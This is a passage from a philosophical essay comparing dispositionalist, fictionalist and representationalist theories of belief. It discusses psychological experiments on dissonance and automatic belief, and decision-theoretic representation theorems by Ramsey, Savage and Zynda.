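These views differ in how well they explain what Ruth does when her circumstances change. Dennett can explain why she calls a taxi at 8:55 by combining her belief with her wish to catch the train, and Davidson can add that the belief and the wish caused her to call it. A fictionalist can make the same prediction from within the story. Posłajko gives up the causal explanation. When Mölder asks what belief talk would then be for, Posłajko proposes that it would show which reasons justified Ruth's action. That does not explain why she called the taxi.

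When the operator moves the train and Ruth finds the platform empty, Dennett and Davidson can both say that she had a false belief, which makes sense against a background of true ones. Posłajko can also say that she was wrong, but not that her error explains why she arrived late. For the fictionalist, she is wrong only within the fiction that people have beliefs, because she has no state that could literally be false.

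Her successes raise the same difficulty. In the deflationist's explanation, she caught the train because she believed it left at 9:10 and it did. On a fictionalist reading, only the claim about the train literally describes the world. Posłajko can accept that she believed the train left at 9:10 and that it did, but not the "because", if it means that her belief helped cause her to arrive in time. Dennett can more easily accept the "because", since he counts a dependable pattern as a cause.

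All of these views have trouble with inference. An interpreter credits Ruth with the belief that she will arrive at 9:50 because a rational person with her other beliefs would conclude this, and would credit her with the same belief if she had read the arrival time on a poster. Davidson could say that one belief caused the other, but we can't use his principle of charity to determine when that has happened. To find out whether Ruth inferred her conclusion from her premises, we need to know what happened in between, but an interpreter leaves out that kind of detail to keep the description short.

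## Representational realism: belief as a stored state that causes action

Representationalists think Ruth works out that she will arrive at 9:50 by retrieving two stored records, one with the content that her train leaves at 9:10 and the other with the content that the journey takes forty minutes. Together, these records cause her to form a third. Schwitzgebel rejects this view but says in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* that it is probably the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy.

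The best-known defender of representational realism was the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor took mental representations to be sentences in an internal language, whose "words" are concepts rather than words of English or Polish. One reason to believe in such a language is that people who can think one thought can usually think others made from the same parts. Anyone who can think that the bus leaves before the train can also think that the train leaves before the bus. We should expect this if thoughts have parts that people can rearrange. Rearranging parts would also explain how people can think things that nobody has thought before, such as that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard.

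### A sentence in a box

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend a version of Fodor's view. They hold that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a structured mental representation. In their view, a set of psychological laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs makes this relation *believing*, rather than hoping or doubting. They call their view psychofunctionalism, and they expect scientists to discover the causal role of belief by experiment, whereas other functionalists take it from common sense.

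Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose some surprising laws of belief. They hold that people acquire beliefs automatically, that evidence against a belief is painful, and that people change their beliefs in whatever way most easily relieves the pain. They also hold that a belief grows stronger the more often someone thinks of it, and that it grows stronger even when the person isn't thinking of it. They use these laws to explain what believing is, so their theory depends on the laws being true.

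Representationalists often say that a belief is an inner sentence in a "belief box", which is shorthand for saying that the sentence plays the role of a belief. Stephen Schiffer introduced the metaphor in 1981, and Fodor developed it. If Ruth believes that the train leaves at 9:10 and her brother hopes that it does, then on this view both have the same inner sentence, but hers is in her belief box and his is in his hope box.

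Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum complain that critics read the metaphor as a theory of memory. The metaphor doesn't imply that all of a person's beliefs are in one place, consistent, or equally easy to find. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do take talk of *storage* literally. They think Ruth stores her belief in the same sense that a computer stores data, and their explanation of Juliet in terms of fragments relies on this.

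### Whether a disposition can cause anything

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a disposition never causes anything until some event triggers it. A fragile glass can stand on a table without breaking until someone knocks it off. With beliefs, they argue, the triggering event is the activation of a mental representation. If Ruth's belief is only a readiness to leave at 8:45, something else has to cause her to leave.

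A dispositionalist could answer that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, as the glass's molecular structure underlies its fragility. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask what would underlie Ruth's disposition. They see no hope of finding one kind of brain state shared by everyone who believes there is a 9:10 train. If the underlying state is psychological instead, the obvious candidate is a mental representation, and the dispositionalist has then accepted their view.

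The point about triggers is weaker than it looks, because a stored record needs a trigger as much as a disposition does. Ruth's record of the timetable was in her memory at midnight too, but she didn't leave for the station until she looked at the clock in the morning. The argument is stronger about what happens after the trigger. Once Ruth has retrieved the record, it interacts with other things to produce her departure, whereas the glass's fragility isn't a separate thing that interacts with the fall. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say the same about personality traits, to which Schwitzgebel compares beliefs. Knowing that Barack Obama is conscientious helps us predict his behaviour, but his conscientiousness isn't an item inside him that acts on his other mental states.

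In *Dispositionalism and Realism*, Bantegnie accepts that dispositions are not causes but denies that this is a problem, because he thinks beliefs needn't be causes either. He is replying to an argument that Posłajko borrows from Frances Egan. We say that a woman gave up smoking because she believed it was bad for her, and Egan sees no reason to think that "because" means anything different here than it does in "the fire started because the wiring was overloaded." Bantegnie answers that many explanations are not causal. Seven is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it, but its divisors don't cause it to be prime. On his view, an action that manifests a belief is part of what having the belief consists in, not an effect of the belief. We can still use beliefs to predict actions, just as we can use the solubility of sugar to predict that it will dissolve in tea.

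This is a good answer to the argument from the word "because". It deals less well with Davidson's point that Ruth may know about both her train and her neighbour's piano practice, yet leave only because of the train. If leaving manifests both beliefs equally, it is hard to see what makes one of them her reason. Bantegnie could ask what she would have done if the neighbour had been away, but she might have left anyway because of the train. A realist can simply say that one belief caused her to leave and the other didn't.

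Inference raises a similar problem. Bantegnie allows that something can cause a person to *acquire* a belief. When Ruth concludes that she will arrive at 9:50, the natural candidates for the cause are her beliefs about the departure time and the length of the journey. But if those beliefs are dispositions and dispositions aren't causes, something else must produce her conclusion, perhaps her conscious thoughts while doing the sum.

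Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 experiment in which people seem to draw an inference without conscious thought. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice it. This made them quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 didn't make them quicker to respond to a 3, as it probably would have if they had merely associated the two numbers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind applies rules of logic to the *form* of its representations. The experiment suggests that people draw some simple inferences automatically, though from a sentence they had just read rather than from a belief about the world.

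Piotr Kozak argues, according to the editors of the Studia Semiotyczne issue, that rationality requires beliefs to be causes. We can call Ruth's departure sensible or foolish in light of her beliefs only if those beliefs caused it. If it merely happened to fit them, she would deserve neither praise nor blame. Kozak infers that beliefs must be distinct inner states with causal powers. Rationality plausibly does require some causal connection, but it doesn't obviously follow that each belief is a separate state.

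### One train with two names

Suppose that posters at the station advertise the Coast Express, and Ruth doesn't know that this is the 9:10. She believes that the 9:10 stops at Millbrook and that the Coast Express doesn't. She is wrong about the Coast Express, but she isn't illogical. Philosophers say that belief is *opaque*, meaning that replacing "the 9:10" in "Ruth believes that the 9:10 stops at Millbrook" with another name for the same train can make a true sentence false.

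Representationalists explain this by saying that Ruth has two mental representations of the train and doesn't know that they stand for the same thing. One leads her to board the 9:10 when she wants to go to Millbrook, and the other leads her to warn a tourist against the Coast Express. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, dispositionalists can report that Ruth behaves differently depending on the name, but they can't explain why.

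They note that Schwitzgebel has treated such cases as in-between belief, so that Ruth sort of believes that the train stops at Millbrook and sort of doesn't. This seems wrong, because she has a firm opinion under each name. A dispositionalist would do better to say that Ruth has two patterns of dispositions, one for each way she identifies the train, and leave psychologists to explain how she comes to have both. That is consistent, but it concedes that the explanation lies in something underlying the dispositions. The representationalist's explanation is good, but it only requires Ruth to keep two separate bodies of information about the train, and these needn't be stored as sentences.

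### Spades, clubs and jokers

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find further evidence of inner structure in *A Study of Thinking* (1956), by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin. When people sort an ordinary pack of playing cards, some make a pile of spades and clubs, and others make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same 26 cards, yet people following the negative one are much slower and make more mistakes.

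On the representationalist's explanation, both sorters recognise a spade *as a spade*. The first can match it directly to what she believes she has to do. The second believes that she has to collect non-diamonds that are non-hearts, so she must translate "spade" into those terms before placing the card. The two beliefs call for the same actions in this task but have different structures, and the one with two negations takes more work to apply.

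The argument from sorting has support beyond that one experiment from the 1950s. Its finding fits the general pattern that negation makes tasks harder. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite 1972 work by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, in which people applied concepts joined by "and" faster and more accurately than concepts joined by "or".

Its weak point is the claim that dispositionalists can't tell the two sorters apart. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that if everything is either an X or a Y, a disposition to sort Xs and a disposition to sort non-Ys ought to be identical. But the sorters are disposed to treat a joker differently, even if they never see one. A joker is neither a diamond nor a heart, so it belongs in the negative sorter's pile, but it isn't a spade or a club, so it doesn't belong in the other sorter's.

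This doesn't explain why the negative sorter is slower, but inner structure does. That structure, however, may belong to the instruction she is repeating to herself rather than to a belief. Dispositionalists can accept that people remember sentences and rehearse them. The evidence would be better if people who learned the rule long ago and forgot its wording still showed the difference.

### A dollar for a lie

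*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports the best-known experiment in the realist's case. Stanford students spent half an hour putting 12 spools on a tray, emptying it and refilling it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to lie to the next participant by saying the tasks had been enjoyable. That participant was really an undergraduate working for the experimenters. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know how much each student had been paid asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting).

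Each group had 20 students. Those who lied for $1 gave the tasks an average rating of +1.35, while those who lied for $20 gave them −0.05. A control group that told no lie gave them −0.45.

If rewards simply made people like whatever earned the reward, the $20 group should have liked the tasks most. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicted the reverse. Dissonance is the discomfort of having thoughts that don't fit together, and Festinger and Carlsmith suggested that its size depends on

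D / (D + C),

where D adds up everything that clashes with what the person did and C adds up everything that fits with it. To invent some numbers, suppose that D is 4 for telling the lie, and that C is 1 for a payment of $1 and 12 for a payment of $20. Then the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8, for the student with one dollar, and 4/16, or 0.25, for the student with twenty. The student with one dollar has much more discomfort to get rid of, and can do so by deciding that the tasks were fun after all.

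Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe this as an interaction among beliefs. The $1 students believed they were good people, but they also believed they had lied for no good reason, which suggested they were bad people. They resolved the conflict by unconsciously revising their opinion of the tasks, because if they had enjoyed turning pegs, they hadn't lied. Common sense wouldn't have predicted this. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a superficialist can only deny that such effects exist or ignore them.

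The original data are less clear than this story. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that all the students detested the tasks before they lied, but nobody asked them at that stage, and the control group's average of −0.45 is nearly neutral. Festinger and Carlsmith also discarded 11 of their 71 students, seven of them from the $1 condition. Two of the seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. People who refuse to go along with a lie are probably the least likely to change their minds, so leaving them out may have exaggerated the effect.

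Later researchers usually varied how much choice people had, instead of how much money they got. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 study by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper that had found a very large effect with ten people in each group.

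In the new study, students wrote arguments for a policy that most of them opposed, usually an increase in tuition fees. The experimenters reminded some of them that they were free to refuse and told others to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies that the university might look into. According to the theory, the students who freely argued against their own opinion should have changed their minds most, because they couldn't tell themselves that the experimenter had made them do it.

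| Average result | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, told to begin | Neutral topic, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Supported the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

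The reminder made students feel freer but made no difference to their opinions. Arguing for the policy moved students' opinions about half a point further than writing on a neutral topic did.

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that even the students who were told to begin felt moderately free, so they may have had dissonance to relieve as well. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that researchers had counted nine earlier studies as support for the theory even though participants in this condition reported feeling even freer. They add that earlier studies of this kind averaged between about 4 and 70 people per group, compared with 1,274 in the new one. But they agree that their result doesn't refute dissonance theory, since they tested only one of the methods researchers use to study it.

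Nobody in the 2024 study got $1 or $20, so it isn't a direct repeat of the 1959 experiment. It does test the same idea, that people change their minds when they lack an excuse for what they have said, and it found no support for it. The students who argued for higher fees may simply have talked themselves round by thinking up arguments. Vaidis and colleagues note that self-persuasion of this kind needn't involve any inner conflict. These students did feel more conflicted, but those who felt most conflicted ended up *less* favourable to the policy. (This is only a correlation. A student who hates the policy is likely to feel conflicted and to go on hating it.)

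A representationalist can accept that the students persuaded themselves, because arguments persuade people through their content. But everyone already knew that arguments can change minds, and a dispositionalist can accept this too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum needed a surprising law of belief that a superficialist could not explain, and the law about missing excuses is now a poor candidate.

### Believing before disbelieving

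Another of their laws is that people automatically believe what they read or hear. Mandelbaum and Ballarini, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, trace this idea to Spinoza. On this view, someone who encounters a new claim believes it immediately, and can reject it only afterwards and with effort. The alternative, which goes back to Descartes, is that she can accept the claim, reject it or suspend judgement when she first encounters it.

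If the mind labels what it stores, a Spinozan mind needs only one label, for falsehoods, because it treats anything unlabelled as true. This saves work, but if something interrupts the labelling, the mind treats a falsehood as true. A Cartesian mind has one label for truths and another for falsehoods, and it treats an unlabelled item as neither true nor false.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, therefore interrupted people who were learning whether statements were true or false. In one experiment, participants read statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words, such as that a "monishna" is a star. After each statement, the word "true" or "false" appeared on a screen. On some trials, a tone sounded shortly afterwards and participants had to press a key. Interruption made participants more likely to later judge false statements true, but not to judge true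 statements false, as a Spinozan would predict.

In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone tested the idea on decisions with consequences. In two experiments, participants read false information about a criminal defendant, some of them while busy with another task. Gilbert and his colleagues reported that the busy participants believed the falsehoods and used them when deciding on a sentence. In a third experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a college student.

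If Gilbert is right, a person can come to believe something she never endorsed, even though someone told her it was false. Realists like this result because it suggests that a mechanism produces beliefs, regardless of what the person would sincerely say.

Later work gives reasons for doubt. People had no prior opinions about monishnas, but Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann used statements that people knew enough to judge, and found that they rejected the false ones even when they were busy. Street and Kingstone (2016) offer a different explanation of the original bias. Interruption leaves people undecided, and when forced to answer "true" or "false", they make an informed guess from the context. Most of what people hear is true, so "true" is often a sensible guess. If so, the bias should disappear when people can say they are unsure, and Street and Kingstone found that it did.

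Automatic belief may still occur with isolated claims about unfamiliar subjects, but it doesn't look like a general law. All sides in this debate assume that memory stores statements, with or without labels, but they disagree about whether an unlabeled one is already a belief. A dispositionalist can reasonably reply that someone who vaguely remembers reading that a monishna is a star, and guesses "true" when pressed, shows little of the pattern we expect of a believer.

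Two of the laws Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use to define believing are therefore in doubt. They can replace those laws, but if they replace every law that fails, they invite Hensel's complaint that nothing could refute realism about belief. Fodor's basic idea is safer, because sorting, inference and opacity support it without any special law about lies or interruptions.

### Beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel argues against that basic idea in a chapter for *The Nature of Belief*, a 2026 collection. He published part of it as *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), where he attributes four theses to "industrial-strength" representationalists such as Fodor and Mandelbaum.

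The first is *Presence*, the claim that in standard cases, a person who believes something has a representation with that content in her mind. *Discreteness* adds that the representation is either there or not, with few borderline cases. In-between belief is a problem for this claim, although Rowbottom (2021) argues in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* that a view like Fodor's can allow for degrees. *Kinematics* is the causal claim that rational actions and inferences come from beliefs and desires interacting because of their contents, or because of inner features that correspond to those contents. According to *Specificity*, each such action or inference comes from particular representations, and not from others that closely resemble them.

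Schwitzgebel then considers Cynthia, who believes that there are a few bottles of beer in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would agree to any of these claims if asked, and would be surprised to find one false. But she can't have stored infinitely many representations.

Representationalists noticed this long ago and distinguished *core* beliefs, which a person stores, from *tacit* beliefs, which she can quickly derive from them. Cynthia's core belief might be that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. She knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that the door is part of the fridge, so she can quickly derive that there is cheap beer in the fridge.

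Schwitzgebel replies that this gives up most of Presence. He sets aside the endless numbers and supposes that Cynthia's beliefs can vary in nine respects, such as brand, price, location and type of container, with ten options for each. That makes a billion beliefs about one small supply of beer. Even if she had stored only 1% of them, she would have ten million representations. So the supposedly standard case, in which a belief has its own stored representation, must be very rare.

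Representationalists could revise the thesis to say that a person believes whatever she can quickly derive from what she has stored, but this would give her too many beliefs. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is can quickly derive that 112 isn't, since its digits add up to 4. But most people who know the rule don't believe this about 112 until they have done the sum. Before that, they are only disposed to *come* to believe it. Schwitzgebel adds that anything follows from a contradiction, so a person with two conflicting representations would arguably believe everything. This objection is weaker, since a representationalist can deny that people run through such proofs in everyday life, or that they bring the conflicting representations together.

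Another problem is what Schwitzgebel, in a 2023 version of the chapter, calls the Problem of Causal Specification. When Cynthia gets up and walks to the fridge, Specificity implies that a particular representation caused her to go, perhaps that there is beer in the fridge, or that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. We ordinarily give either explanation without caring which is right, and it would be odd to think we must look inside her brain to say why she got up.

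The most promising reply is that Cynthia has stored something more like a map than a list of sentences. One map of a fridge can show that the beer is in the door, below the eggs and to the right of the milk, without a separate item for each fact. Moore and Botterill likewise stress that people store beliefs in diverse formats. The map would explain why so many descriptions of Cynthia's reason for getting up are equally good, since they all describe what one state represents.

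This reply would make Presence and Specificity false as Schwitzgebel states them, because the more of Cynthia's knowledge we put on the map, including brands, prices and how sure she is of the number of bottles, the less the map resembles a collection of discrete beliefs. A modest form of Kinematics could still be true, because Cynthia would still have a stored state that represents where the beer is and helps cause her to fetch it. Someone could hold that belief depends on such states but deny that each belief has its own, and the problem of tacit belief wouldn't refute that view.

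### Whether response times could settle the matter

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that some beliefs have a stored representation and others don't, and they think experiments can be used to distinguish them. Deriving something takes longer than retrieving it, so a person who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but not the belief that there are fewer than 127, should be quicker to judge that there are eight. They add that this holds only if other things are equal. Someone may need a long time to remember a password she hasn't used for months, but much less time to work out that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush.

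In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could realistically run such a test. A question about beer and a question about Lucky Lager may take different amounts of time to answer just because of their wording. Activity in brain areas involved in inference wouldn't settle the matter either, because those areas might be active for many other reasons. He concludes that the distinction between core and tacit beliefs is "a useless posit of a fake difference".

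Better designs could remove part of this difficulty. An experimenter might tell one group that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of a certain fridge, tell another group that there is beer in that fridge, and ask everyone the next day whether there is beer in it. Both groups would hear the same question, so its wording couldn't explain a difference in how fast they answered. Familiar words might still speed up the second group, but the experimenter could test bilingual people in a different language from the one they heard the news in. A harder problem is that people in the first group might conclude at once that there is beer in the fridge and store that too. If so, the groups would answer equally fast, even if representationalists were right.

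Schwitzgebel is probably right, then, that failing to find a difference would show little. But a clear difference would be evidence that people had retrieved one answer and derived the other, and it is too early to call the distinction fake. It would still take more to change his mind. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he says he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could point to the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. A gap of a few milliseconds between two answers about beer would suggest that such structures exist, but it wouldn't identify one or show that people without it lack the belief.

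## Whether choices alone fix what an agent believes

Response times may never show which beliefs a person has stored, but we can observe her choices. If believing something is just being ready to act as if it were true, then all the choices she makes, and those she would make in situations she never meets, should settle what she believes and how confident she is. Two mathematical results seem to confirm this. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the American statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 both showed how to work out a person's credences from her preferences. Such results, which philosophers call representation theorems, prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility.

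Suppose Ruth has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and her credence that it will rain is 0.3. A utility is a number that represents how much she values an outcome. Leaving the umbrella at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Taking it has a utility of 6 either way, because it keeps her dry but is a nuisance to carry. To find the expected utility of each option, we multiply its utility in each kind of weather by her credence in that weather, then add the results.

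Leaving it: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

Taking it: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 6

We worked out from Ruth's credence that she leaves it, whereas Ramsey and Savage started with choices and worked out credences. Philosophers disagree about which explains the other. Elliott describes the two sides in a recent draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Constructivists think preferences come first and Ruth's 0.3 only summarises a pattern in them. Realists think her credence is a psychological state in its own right, which helps to cause her preferences.

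### Ramsey's coin

We could try to measure Ruth's credence by finding out how much she would pay for a bet on rain. Ramsey thought this method was basically sound but inexact. An extra dollar may matter less to her the more she already has, she may enjoy or dislike gambling, and the offer of a bet may itself change her opinion. He also didn't think she could measure her credence by how strongly she feels that it will rain, since people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of.

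The difficulty is that a choice depends on desires as well as beliefs, and we know neither at the start. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs Ramsey's way around this. It begins with a proposition that Ruth doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin will land heads. She does care about her walk, and prefers a dry one to a wet one. Offer her a choice between two arrangements. In one, she gets a dry walk if the coin lands heads and a wet walk if it lands tails. In the other, she gets the wet walk for heads and the dry walk for tails. Call her credence in heads *b*, the value of a dry walk *D* and the value of a wet walk *W*. If she is indifferent between the arrangements, then

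*bD* + (1 − *b*)*W* = *bW* + (1 − *b*)*D*.

Since *D* and *W* differ, this is possible only if *b* is one half.

We can now use the coin to measure how much Ruth values things. We give a wet walk the value 0 and a dry walk the value 10. These numbers are as arbitrary as 0 and 100 degrees for the freezing and boiling points of water. Something she likes exactly as much as a coin toss between a wet walk and a dry one has the value 5. Something she likes exactly as much as a toss between that and a dry walk has the value 7.5. We can keep halving the intervals in this way until we have narrowed the value of carrying an umbrella down to 6.

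We measure her credence in rain only after finding how much she values each outcome. She values a dry walk at 10 and a wet walk at 0. If she leaves the umbrella at home, she gets a wet walk if it rains and a dry one if it doesn't. Suppose she likes this gamble exactly as much as a guaranteed outcome she values at 7. Her credence in rain is the difference in value between a dry walk and that outcome, divided by the difference between a dry walk and a wet one, which is (10 − 7) / (10 − 0), or 0.3.

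Ramsey assumed throughout that Ruth maximises expected utility, though he admitted that this theory "cannot be made adequate to all the facts" and called it a useful approximation. Bradley therefore thinks that Ramsey showed how to measure credences, given a theory of how they combine with desires, but did not show that the theory is true. Similarly, we measure temperature by the height of a column of mercury, given a theory of how mercury expands, without concluding that temperature is that height. A realist can consistently use Ramsey's method, and Ramsey himself described partial belief as a causal component of action.

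### What Savage's theorem makes unique

Savage's method, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, is easier to connect with real choices. We offer Ruth a prize and let her choose between winning it if it rains and winning it if a ticket drawn at random from 100 is one of the first 20. If she chooses rain, we increase the number of winning tickets until she switches. If she switches at about 30, her credence in rain is about 0.3.

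In Savage's general theory, an act is a rule that gives an outcome for every state the world might be in. He assumes that Ruth can rank all such acts consistently. He also assumes that if two acts lead to the same outcome in some states, she ranks them by what they lead to in the others (the "sure-thing principle"). If she prefers one outcome to another, she must prefer it whatever state the world is in. The size of the prize can't affect which of two events she would rather bet on. The remaining conditions are more technical, and one of them requires infinitely many states.

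If Ruth's preferences meet these conditions, exactly one probability function, together with some utility function, represents her as maximising expected utility. (The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.) The theorem shows that her choices fix her credences only if we assume that her credences obey the laws of probability, that she combines them with utilities by the standard formula, and that each outcome has the same utility in every state. If we relax any of these assumptions, other credences fit her preferences just as well.

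Bradley finds the last restriction especially implausible. Hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot afternoon, while swimming is the other way round. A person who chooses chocolate in the cold and a swim in the heat breaks one of Savage's conditions, so Savage can detect this sort of reversal. But somebody may prefer chocolate to water in all weathers and care about the difference much more when it is cold. Her preferences could still meet all of Savage's conditions, so he can't detect this difference of degree.

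### Three credences for one umbrella

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) relaxed the other two restrictions. We can multiply each of Ruth's credences by 9 and add 1, which gives a scale from 1 to 10. Her credence in rain is then 3.7 and her credence in dry weather is 7.3. These numbers break the laws of probability, because they add up to 11 while the credence for a certainty is 10. If Ruth used them in the standard formula, she would often choose differently. But her choices stay the same if we also change the formula so that she subtracts 1 from each credence before multiplying.

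Leaving it: (3.7 − 1) × 0 + (7.3 − 1) × 10 = 63

Taking it: (3.7 − 1) × 6 + (7.3 − 1) × 6 = 54

Both results are nine times what they were before, so Ruth still leaves the umbrella at home. The same will be true of any other choice we offer her.

We can now keep the standard formula and the laws of probability but let the value of an outcome depend on the weather. Suppose Ruth's credence in rain is 0.6, and everything matters less to her when it rains and more when it is dry. We multiply the utility of each outcome by 0.5 if it rains and by 1.75 if it is dry.

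Leaving it: 0.6 × (0.5 × 0) + 0.4 × (1.75 × 10) = 7

Taking it: 0.6 × (0.5 × 6) + 0.4 × (1.75 × 6) = 6

Here even the totals are the same as they were originally. There is nothing special about 0.6. If an option is worth *a* in rain and *b* in dry weather, then for any credence *q* between 0 and 1,

*q* × (0.3/*q*)*a* + (1 − *q*) × (0.7/(1 − *q*))*b* = 0.3*a* + 0.7*b*.

Whether we assigned Ruth a credence of 0.01 or 0.99, we could adjust her utilities to predict every choice she makes between acts whose results depend on the weather.

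This is a bigger problem for the claim that choices fix beliefs than Zynda's rescaling. On Zynda's scale, Ruth is still more confident of dry weather than of rain, and anyone can recover the original numbers by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, so it is natural to say he has described the same state of mind in different units. But a person whose credence in rain is 0.6 thinks rain is more likely than not, someone whose credence is 0.3 thinks the opposite, and no change of units turns one opinion into the other.

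The problem also arises in health insurance, where, as the economist Mononen mentions, money may be worth more to people when they are ill. Suppose Ruth thinks she has a 25% chance of falling ill, and that a dollar would then be worth three times as much to her. A policy that pays $1,000 if she falls ill has an expected benefit to her of 0.25 × 3 × 1,000 = 750. Each dollar of the premium costs her 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, since she pays whether or not she falls ill, so she will pay up to $500. An insurer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her will conclude that she puts her chance of falling ill at 50%, twice her real credence.

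In a 1971 letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described a similar case, in which a man bets on whether his beloved wife will survive an operation. The man might refuse to bet on her death even if he thought it likely, because money would be worth little to him without her. Savage agreed that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better came along. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities "is not a choice-based property of the model". Savage gets a single set of probabilities for Ruth because he assumes that the weather doesn't affect her utilities, and he can't tell from her choices whether this is true.

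### From a good description to a state of mind

Many philosophers have tried to use representation theorems to show that rational credences obey the laws of probability. They argue that rational preferences meet conditions like Savage's, and that anyone whose preferences meet them can be described as having probabilities for credences. Zynda objects that someone who can be described this way may not actually have such credences, since Ruth can equally be described as having credences of 3.7 and 7.3.

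Zynda thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with a dilemma. They can say that ascribing credences to Ruth only interprets her preferences, or that only the *order* of her credences is real. Then the theorem may give them what they want, but the exact numbers belong to our description and not to Ruth. Or they can say that she really does have numerical credences, but then they need some other reason, such as simplicity, to prefer one description to its rivals. Zynda leans towards the view that only the order is real, which he calls weak realism.

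Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that weak realism leaves out too much. If you can choose whether a prize depends on 2 + 2 being 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, you decide at once. You would need longer to decide between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. A natural explanation is that your credences are far apart in the first case and close together in the second. Weak realists can't give this explanation, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart credences are. They also can't say that Ruth is more confident of rain than her husband is, because the two rankings have no common scale.

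Weak realists also face a difficulty about the ranking of credences. Zynda wanted to keep whatever is common to all the descriptions that fit a person's preferences, and he thought that the order of her credences would survive. It survives his own rescaling, but if we allow utilities to depend on the weather, some of the descriptions that fit Ruth make her more confident of rain than of dry weather, and others make her less confident. What those descriptions have in common therefore doesn't determine which she thinks more likely. Stefánsson (2016) avoids this by treating comparisons of confidence, but not numerical credences, as primitive and psychologically real. He can say that Ruth is more confident of dry weather, but her choices don't settle whether she is.

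Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that we should treat credence as a primitive concept. They concluded that the main attempts to define it in terms of betting or preference all fail. One of their examples is a Zen monk who gazes at a mountain and is quite sure which mountain it is, but has no preferences about anything, so offering him a bet would be pointless. If such a monk is possible, a credence can't be a pattern in someone's preferences. A primitive concept in their sense needn't be mysterious, since we can still learn about credences from their role in a good theory of belief and decision.

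A constructivist will probably deny that the monk has credences, or say that he has them only because he would bet in certain ways if he started to care about money. The second answer is hard to maintain because it assumes that his opinion about the mountain would stay the same when he began to care, and the constructivist was supposed to explain that opinion.

Meacham and Weisberg give a similar example in which Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences meet Savage's conditions, acquires all of Moriarty's credences and utilities but keeps his own preferences. The theorem would still assign him his old credences. This begs the question against constructivists, who think that an agent's credences can't change in this way while his preferences stay the same. But it does show that the mathematics doesn't rule out such a case.

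They are more persuasive when they ask what kind of claim the constructivist is making. It might be an empirical claim that the theorem correctly describes real people. But real people often break the conditions. In a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires that

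0.11 × *u*($1 million) > 0.10 × *u*($5 million),

and the second requires the reverse. No utilities satisfy both. The constructivist might say that expected utility theory is roughly right, but other theories at the same level of abstraction predict people's choices better. Or she might say only that the theorem *would* describe people who met the conditions, but nobody has evidence about the minds of such people.

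Alternatively, she could define "credence" as the number that the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg reply that most of us would then have no credences, because our preferences don't meet the theorem's conditions. Advising anyone to maximise expected utility would also be useless, because people with credences in the new sense would do so by definition, and people without them couldn't take the advice.

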